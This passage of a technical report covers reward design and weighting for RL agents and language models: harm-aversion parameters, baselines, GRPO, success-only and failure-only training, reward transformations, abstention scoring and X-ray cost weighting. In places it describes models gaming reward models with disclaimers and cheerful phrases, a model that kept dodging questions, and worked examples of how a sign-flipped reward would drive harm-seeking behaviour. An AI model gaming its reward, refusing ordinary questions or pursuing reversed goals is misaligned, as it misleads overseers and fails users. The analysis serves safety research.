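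Harm aversion can also reduce harm with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%. With the harm-aversion parameter λ set to 100, the best daily dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams. These results were calculated from trial data, and nobody gave patients the lower dose to test them.

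The method depends on what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment, which no trial can observe directly. The agent has to infer this from a causal model, and a wrong model will give a wrong estimate of the harm. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any objective based only on actual outcomes will recommend needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. Their theorem shows that such a change exists, but not how likely it is.

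Designers also have to choose the default against which harm is measured. A doctor who withholds a cure does no harm compared with no treatment, but may do a great deal of harm compared with standard care.

A large λ would be dangerous if its sign were wrong. Richens and colleagues call an agent with a negative λ "harm seeking". In the treatment example, even a slightly negative λ makes the agent prefer the second treatment. By this reference's calculation, if the agent could also kill every patient, it would do so once λ was below −2. Killing everyone would reduce survival to 0 but cause an expected harm of 0.5, so at λ = −3 it scores 1.5 and the second treatment scores 1.1. The weights of 10 and 100 that the researchers tried in the drug example would be far past −2 if their sign were flipped.

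### Whether a heavy penalty just makes the agent do nothing

The usual objection to these methods is that a cautious enough agent is useless, and attainable utility preservation is a clear example. In most of the gridworlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run. The agent could then pursue none of its auxiliary goals, so the normalised penalty for finishing was exactly 1, and the total reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues report that with λ above 1, the agent never finished. This happened because the software counted everything after the end as 0, the same implicit zero that made other agents prolong or shorten their runs.

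Turner and colleagues reply that designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. With this approach, an agent that does nothing at first is a sign that the penalty is working. The approach works only if some value of λ makes the agent both useful and safe. Such a value existed in their gridworlds, but it may not exist for every task, particularly if the task requires large changes.

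For tasks like that, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest deliberate exceptions to the penalty. Designers usually have a much clearer idea of the one large effect they want than of all the effects they don't want, so they can exempt that effect and penalize everything else. A mistake in the exemption could also exempt effects they didn't intend, and the penalty wouldn't protect against those.

Penalising only harm also keeps an agent useful, because the agent is still free to help people as much as it can. Under such a penalty, the assistant in the investment example makes the clever trade, which a penalty on every change would discourage. But designers then need to know what people value, and the main attraction of a general side-effect penalty was that it didn't require this knowledge.

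The objection is weakest where doing nothing is safe and designers can afford to experiment. A warehouse robot that stays still wastes some of its owner's time, and if the owner lowers the penalty too far, the robot may break a few boxes before the penalty is raised again. The objection is much stronger for a system that drives a car or runs a hospital, where inaction can kill people. Lowering the penalty until something goes wrong is no better when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

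## Trained networks with unequal weights on success and failure

A small simulated agent can try every move thousands of times, so it has a fair chance of finding the best plan its reward allows. A language model tries only a tiny fraction of the answers it could give, so what it learns depends on which answers it tries and how strongly each reward changes it. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore alter the trained network even when the best behaviour stays the same.

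### The learning baseline

Most of the training methods below adjust a network after each answer by an amount proportional to

(r − V) × ∇ log π(y)

Here y is the answer, r is its reward, π(y) is the probability the network gave it, and V is the learning baseline. Moving the network's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y) makes the answer more likely. The update makes the answer more likely if r is above V and less likely if r is below V.

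Rewarding an agent instead of punishing it less makes no real difference to which policy is best, but it does affect a network that is still learning, because the network's updates depend on the sign of r − V, the reward minus the predicted value. A positive difference strengthens whatever produced the action, while a negative one weakens it without specifying what should replace it.

In a made-up example, a delivery robot can take a route worth 1 or a route worth 3. It starts with an even chance of taking each, V is 0, and it tries the worse route first. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises its chance of taking that route again to 73%. If we first subtract 4 from both rewards, making them −3 and −1, the same trip lowers that chance to 5%, although the better route is still worth 2 more.

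The two versions still learn the same thing on average. The robot was equally likely to try either route first, and averaged over both possibilities, the first update moves it equally far towards the better route with either set of rewards. This holds in general if the network learns from its own current answers. The probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the average update. The baseline then affects only how much each update varies by chance, and engineers usually set it near the average reward to reduce that variation.

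GRPO, a common method for training language models, automatically removes the effect of the reward's zero point and scale. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The adjusted rewards are 1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones, whether the original rewards were 1 and 0 or 1 and −1. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, therefore changes nothing. To change what the network learns, designers have to subtract a baseline other than the average or weight successes and failures differently.

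Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, describe the balance with two quantities, the total push towards successes and the total push away from failures. If a share p of the answers is right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the pushes are p(1 − V) and (1 − p)V. For a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, this gives:

| Baseline | Push towards successes | Push away from failures |
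|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 (the average) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

With a baseline of 0, the network learns only from its successes, and with a baseline of 1, only from its failures.

### Learning from an older copy's answers

The argument that the baseline makes no difference on average fails if the answers come from another model. This is common because waiting for fresh answers after every update is slow, so engineers often reuse answers from a slightly outdated copy of the model. Researchers call this off-policy training. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied how the baseline affects it. They expected a low baseline to work better, since a model has little to learn from another model's mistakes if it would rarely make them itself.

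They worked out where training ends up in a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every answer. Let μ(y) be the older copy's probability of giving answer y, and let its average reward be A. As long as V is below A, the new probability of each answer approaches

π(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (A − V)

where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. When V reaches A, the model typically keeps a single answer and drops all the others.

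In an example with numbers made up for this report, the older copy gives a useless answer (reward 0) 30% of the time, a good one (0.8) 60% of the time, and the best one (1) 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.58.

| Baseline | Good answer | Best answer | Useless answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.58 |
| −1 | 68% | 13% | 19% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0.83 |
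| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |

With a baseline of 0.5, the model settles on the good answer and stops giving the best one. It can't recover the best answer in later rounds, because it is never rewarded for an answer it doesn't give. With a baseline of 0, the model stops giving the useless answer but still gives the best one. If each trained model supplies the answers for the next round, the best answer's share reaches 61% after ten rounds and 94% after twenty. A baseline of −1 also preserves the best answer, but its share grows more slowly.

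Arnal and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An older copy of the model gave eight answers to each question, and they replaced it with the current model every 250 steps. Accuracy tended to improve as they raised the baseline towards the average of the eight rewards, but collapsed once the baseline reached it. They ran the larger Llama model seven times with the baseline at the average, and all seven runs collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, a twentieth of the gap between the two rewards, made training more stable.

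Lowering the baseline by 0.1 has this effect because it adds 0.1 × log π(y) to the training objective for every answer the older copy gave, right or wrong, which makes the new model imitate the older one slightly. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret the lower baseline this way. The shift therefore acts much like the penalty that kept GPT-2 writing fluent English.

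Arnal and colleagues also report that their method learned faster than GRPO and reached higher final accuracy when the answers were out of date, though they want further tests before drawing a firm conclusion. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), another group compared the two methods on seven mathematics tests. Average accuracy was 48.4% with the lowered baseline and 46.4% with GRPO. The lowered baseline did better on four of the tests, by as much as 9 points, and worse on the three drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions. I think these results show only that neither method is clearly better. The collapse when the baseline reaches the average is better supported, since the theory predicted it and it happened in every run.

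### Successes only and failures only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, took the two extremes and trained models on nothing but their successes or nothing but their failures. The models learned from their own current answers, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. The full objective is the sum of two parts:

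(total probability of the right answers) − (total probability of the wrong answers)

Training on successes maximises the first part alone, and training on failures the second. The training set had 7,500 mathematics problems.

Each model's score is Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of its k attempts was right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 measures how often a model finds a right answer within 256 attempts, so it falls when a model keeps repeating itself. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math on MATH, a general test, and on the harder AIME 2025 competition.

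| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both (PPO, another standard method) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

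A model that was never rewarded for right answers became almost as accurate as models trained in the usual way. It also kept giving varied answers, whereas the model trained only on successes did worse than the untrained model when both had 256 tries. The differences in the last column are weak evidence because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 53.3% and 50.0% are one problem apart.

The update rule explains how a model can learn from failures alone. Suppose a model is choosing its next word and gives the wrong word a probability of 60%, the right word 30% and another acceptable word 10% (this report's own figures). If it picks the wrong word, the update lowers that word's score in proportion to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It raises the right word's score by 0.18 and the other acceptable word's by 0.06, in the same ratio as their existing probabilities. If the model picks the right word and learns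 from the success, that word's score rises by 0.21, while the wrong word's falls by 0.18 and the other acceptable word's by 0.03. Repeated many times, updates from successes push the probability of every alternative towards zero, including good ones. Updates from failures shift probability to the alternatives the model already rated as plausible, and they stop when the model no longer makes mistakes.

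Training on failures therefore depends on the model already being able to produce good answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted version for models that start with a lot of relevant ability, such as the Qwen models. They trained a second model, Qwen3-4B, in its "non-thinking" mode, which is weaker than its "thinking" mode. Training on failures raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% of its thinking mode, so the model already had the ability. Training on successes did not improve its accuracy. Some models also improved under the faulty rewards that Shao and colleagues tested, so an improvement over the untrained model is weak evidence about what the model learned from the reward.

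Decugis and colleagues tested milder imbalances by training models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. They kept the push towards successes fixed and changed only the push away from failures. When successes dominated, the models quickly lost variety, much as Zhu and colleagues found. When failures dominated, the models improved fast at first, but later their reward and their chance of solving a problem in 100 tries both fell. This seems to contradict the finding that training on failures preserves variety.

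Their explanation is that correct programs resemble one another, but programs can fail in many unrelated ways. What the network learns from unrelated failures mostly cancels out, leaving one crude lesson, such as to avoid words that aren't code. In the smaller model, up to 90% of the total change was in the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into words. The two results may be compatible if the damage takes longer to appear than the mathematics experiments lasted, or if it is specific to programming, but nobody has settled this.

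They conclude that no fixed ratio is best throughout training. Their method adjusts the weights during training. It favours balance while the model is exploring and favours suppressing failures later. It reached its best single-try accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting for the smaller model, and 2,000 steps earlier for the larger one.

### Bending a learned reward

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check whether an answer is right. For qualities like helpfulness, developers use reward models trained on human judgements, and they often add several of these rewards together. A very helpful and dangerous answer can then get the same total as one that is fairly good in both respects. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, proposed bending each reward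 before adding it, so that low scores count for more and further improvements to high scores count for less. They called this the Inada reward transformation, after a set of conditions that economists impose on utility functions. With the settings that worked best, it is:

- ln(r − τ + 1), if r is above τ
- 2(r − τ), if r is at or below τ

The threshold τ replaces zero as the reference point. Rewards above τ have diminishing returns, as in SFELLA, the loss-averse curve tested in gridworlds. Losses below τ grow linearly at twice the original rate, a much milder penalty than SFELLA's exponential one.

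The team set τ to 0, but the zero of a reward learned from comparisons is arbitrary. To illustrate with this report's own figures, suppose a harmful answer scores −1 and a harmless one scores 1. After the transformation, they are 2.7 points apart. Adding 3 to every score would leave the reward model's fit to the human comparisons unchanged, but the transformed gap would be only 0.5. Anyone who uses the method with a new reward model therefore has to find a new threshold.

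Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) presented the work again at a workshop, under the same title and with the same main results. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters and applied the curve to the harmlessness reward but not the helpfulness reward. A larger model then compared answers from the model trained this way with answers from one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. On harmlessness, the model trained with the curve won about 34% of the comparisons, lost about 11% and tied 55%, so it won 75% of those that had a winner. The two models were nearly level on helpfulness.

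They also tried each half of the curve separately. The table gives wins as a share of comparisons that had a winner.

| Harmlessness above 0 | Harmlessness below 0 | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | Doubled | 75% | 52% |
| Logarithm | Unchanged | 88% | 7% |
| Unchanged | Doubled | 65% | 60% |

Doubling the losses alone gave most of the benefit and made the model more helpful than the full curve did. The model in the middle row, trained with a flattened reward for harmlessness, became very unhelpful, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that it kept dodging questions. This is hard to explain, because flattening that reward should leave more room for helpfulness. The model's 88% is also less impressive than it looks, because 82% of those comparisons were ties. Because the parts of the curve have such unpredictable effects, it needs testing on more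 than one small model before anyone relies on it.

The team suggest that the curve also makes it harder for a model to exploit flaws in the reward model. When someone asked how to tell whether a surge protector still worked, the model trained on the plain sum asked for clarification, added "I hope this helps!" and a smiley, and then said it was not a doctor. It had apparently learned that disclaimers score well on harmlessness and cheerful phrases on helpfulness. The model trained with the curve suggested plugging the device in to see whether it lit up. The second answer fits the team's suggestion, because a curve that flattens high scores leaves little to gain from adding more disclaimers. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and a count of such tricks across many answers would be far more convincing.

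### Scoring "I don't know"

Designers who want a model to admit ignorance face a similar choice of weights. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing has an expected score of

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero, and guessing therefore pays, when

p > c/(1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence at which guessing pays |
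|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Most exams give no marks for either a wrong answer or a blank, so a candidate should always guess. A model trained with the same scoring also learns to guess.

The score for "I don't know" doesn't have to be zero. If R, I and W are the scores for a right answer, "I don't know" and a wrong answer, guessing has the higher expected score when the probability of being right is above (I − W)/(R − W). This threshold depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all three has no effect, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 work exactly like 1, 0 and −1. The position of zero does matter if someone later doubles the negative scores. Doubling them raises the required confidence from 50% to 67% with scores of 1, 0 and −1, but changes nothing with 2, 1 and 0 because none of those scores is negative.

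A model learns when to say "I don't know" by comparing that answer's score with a baseline, here the average score of its answers to the same question. In this report's own example, the model answers each question eight times, and a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. On a hard question, it gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average is −0.375, so "I don't know" is above average and the update reinforces it. On an easy question, with six right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average is 0.625, so the update discourages "I don't know". In general, if the penalty for a wrong answer is c, "I don't know" is above average whenever the share of right answers among the attempts is below c/(1 + c). This is the right threshold, because below it an attempt scores less than 0 on average.

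With a fixed baseline of 0, the score for "I don't know" would equal the baseline, so the update for that answer would always be zero. Training on successes alone has the same problem. A model that never says "I don't know" in training can't learn to say it under either method, no matter how large the penalty for mistakes, so designers may have to teach it the phrase first.

The calculation uses the share of attempts that are right, which may differ from the confidence the model expresses. If the model states the same false belief in all eight attempts, the penalty will discourage that belief, but the group contains no better answer to reinforce. As with penalties for side effects, a very large c produces a model that hardly ever answers. With c at 99, the model should decline to answer even when it is 98% sure.

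### When unequal costs weaken learning

A doctor reading an X-ray has good reason to use a penalty as large as 99, because missing a case of pneumonia could kill the patient, while telling a healthy patient that they may have it causes some inconvenience. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should clear a patient only when at least 99% sure they are healthy. Engineers who train a network to read X-rays often use this ratio in training by multiplying the loss from each missed case by 99.

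Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that this made the network worse, even when they judged it by the same 99-to-1 costs. They compared two methods. In the first, they trained a network with the unequal costs from the beginning. In the second, they trained it with equal costs, so that it simply learned how likely each disease was, and adjusted its predictions afterwards. If the network gives a disease a probability q, the adjusted prediction for a two-way choice is

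99q / (99q + 1 − q)

The experiments used deep neural networks trained on chest X-rays and vision transformers, a second type of network, trained on two standard sets of everyday images. In each case, errors on one class counted 99 times as much as other errors, and each method was run five times. The table gives the average loss on new images, calculated with these unequal weights, so lower is better.

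| Costly class | Unequal costs in training | Equal costs, adjusted afterwards | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

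The second method had the lower average loss every time. Except for infiltration, its worst run beat the first method's best run. Diagnoses improved less, because a slightly better probability often leads to the same decision. A score for correct classification rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but stayed the same for an enlarged heart and for infiltration.

Autor and colleagues explain this with an idea from economics. A network in training must learn to detect what an image shows and to choose a prediction based on that. Unequal weights give it the right incentive for the second task but can weaken its incentive for the first. With weights of 99 to 1, the best prediction for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia is 92%. For a 50% chance it is 99%, and for a 90% chance it is 99.9%. Because the network should report a high probability in all three cases, it gains little by learning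 to tell them apart.

Suppose a network gives a group of patients a 50% chance of pneumonia, and could learn to divide them into equal groups with chances of 30% and 70%. With equal error weights, this would reduce its average loss from 0.693 to 0.611. With error weights of 99 to 1, scaled so that a network that always answers 50% has the same loss as before, the loss would fall from 0.056 to 0.053. By this report's calculation, the incentive to learn the distinction is only about 4% as large. Multiplying both error weights by 25 would not really restore it, because engineers would have to make each learning step smaller to keep training stable.

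The effect is not universal. Autor and colleagues note that unequal costs increase the incentive to learn when the probabilities are extreme, so such costs might help on tasks where the first stages of learning are very easy. In the earlier studies they cite, it made little difference whether the costs were applied during or after training. Autor and colleagues also tested a network trained on equal costs and never adjusted, and it did much worse than the one trained on unequal costs. Designers therefore still need to use the unequal costs, but in these tasks they do better to apply them after training.

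The language model results only appear to point the other way, because the weights in that study didn't represent anybody's values. Zhu and colleagues got their best scores by giving successes a tenth of the weight of failures, but they used those weights only because they improved learning, and they judged the models by how many problems they solved within a given number of tries. In the X-ray case, the weights did represent people's values and made learning worse. There is no particular reason for the weights that help a network learn to match the weights that express what people care about, so designers who use one number for both purposes may get neither right.

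Adjusting after training is easy for an X-ray classifier, which gives a probability for each disease. It is harder for a language model, which produces an answer but not the probabilities of its possible consequences. Developers could train a separate model to estimate those probabilities, then apply the weights on success and failure when choosing between several answers. This would also keep those weights in one short formula, where someone could find and correct a wrong sign without retraining anything. However, it would also give an accurate model of harm to anyone who wanted to reverse the formula, as with the drug company's toxicity predictor.

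### What a wrong sign would do

All of these experiments used rewards with the correct sign, and the rewards for mathematics and programming were nearly perfect measures of what the researchers wanted. Only the reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness were seriously misspecified, and the evidence there is a handful of sample answers. The closest experiment to a reversed reward in a language model since GPT-2 is by Shao and colleagues, who did not vary the weights on success and failure. We can still work out from the formulas what a reversal would probably do, but the reasoning below is this report's own and nobody has tested it.

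A reward that scores every answer as simply right or wrong has a floor, because the worst possible answer scores the same as a slightly wrong one. Reversing this reward would train a model to answer wrongly, but not to prefer the most harmful mistakes. If the model learned only from answers that the reversed reward scores as successes, it would copy its own wrong answers and soon keep repeating a few of them. If it learned only from those scored as failures, it would abandon right answers and fall back on other answers it gave a high probability. A graded reward like the one for GPT-2 has no such floor, so a model trained on its reverse can keep improving its score by giving worse answers.

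With the lowered baseline that Arnal and colleagues recommend, the effect of a sign error depends on where it occurs in the calculation. If someone reverses the reward before the program subtracts the average, the small addition that makes the new model imitate the old one keeps its correct sign, and the model would probably stay coherent while pursuing the wrong answers. This seems to have happened with GPT-2. If the error reverses the difference after the subtraction, the addition changes sign too, which effectively puts the baseline above the average, where Arnal and colleagues saw training collapse. A collapse wastes a training run, but somebody would notice it, and a broken model is less dangerous than a competent one with reversed goals.

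The position of the error matters even more for the curve that Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied to harmlessness. Suppose a mildly harmful answer scores −1 and a severely harmful one scores −5. Reversing the sign of a plain reward puts the severe answer ahead by 4 points. If the sign is reversed after the curve has doubled the losses, the severe answer is ahead by 8. But if it is reversed before the curve, for example because someone swapped the labels in the human comparisons, the scores become 1 and 5, and the logarithm reduces the severe answer's lead to 1.1 points.

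This difference could change what the model writes, because training also penalises it for departing from its original style. Maura-Rivero and colleagues gave that penalty a weight of 0.2. If we ignore the helpfulness reward, the formula used earlier for GPT-2 implies that a lead of 1.1 points would make severe answers more common than mild ones only if the original model wrote them at least 1/243 as often. With the plain reversed reward, severe answers would become more common even if they had originally been several hundred million times rarer than mild ones. So a logarithm above the threshold gives substantial protection against an error in the data or the reward model, but the doubled penalty below it makes an error later in the program more dangerous.
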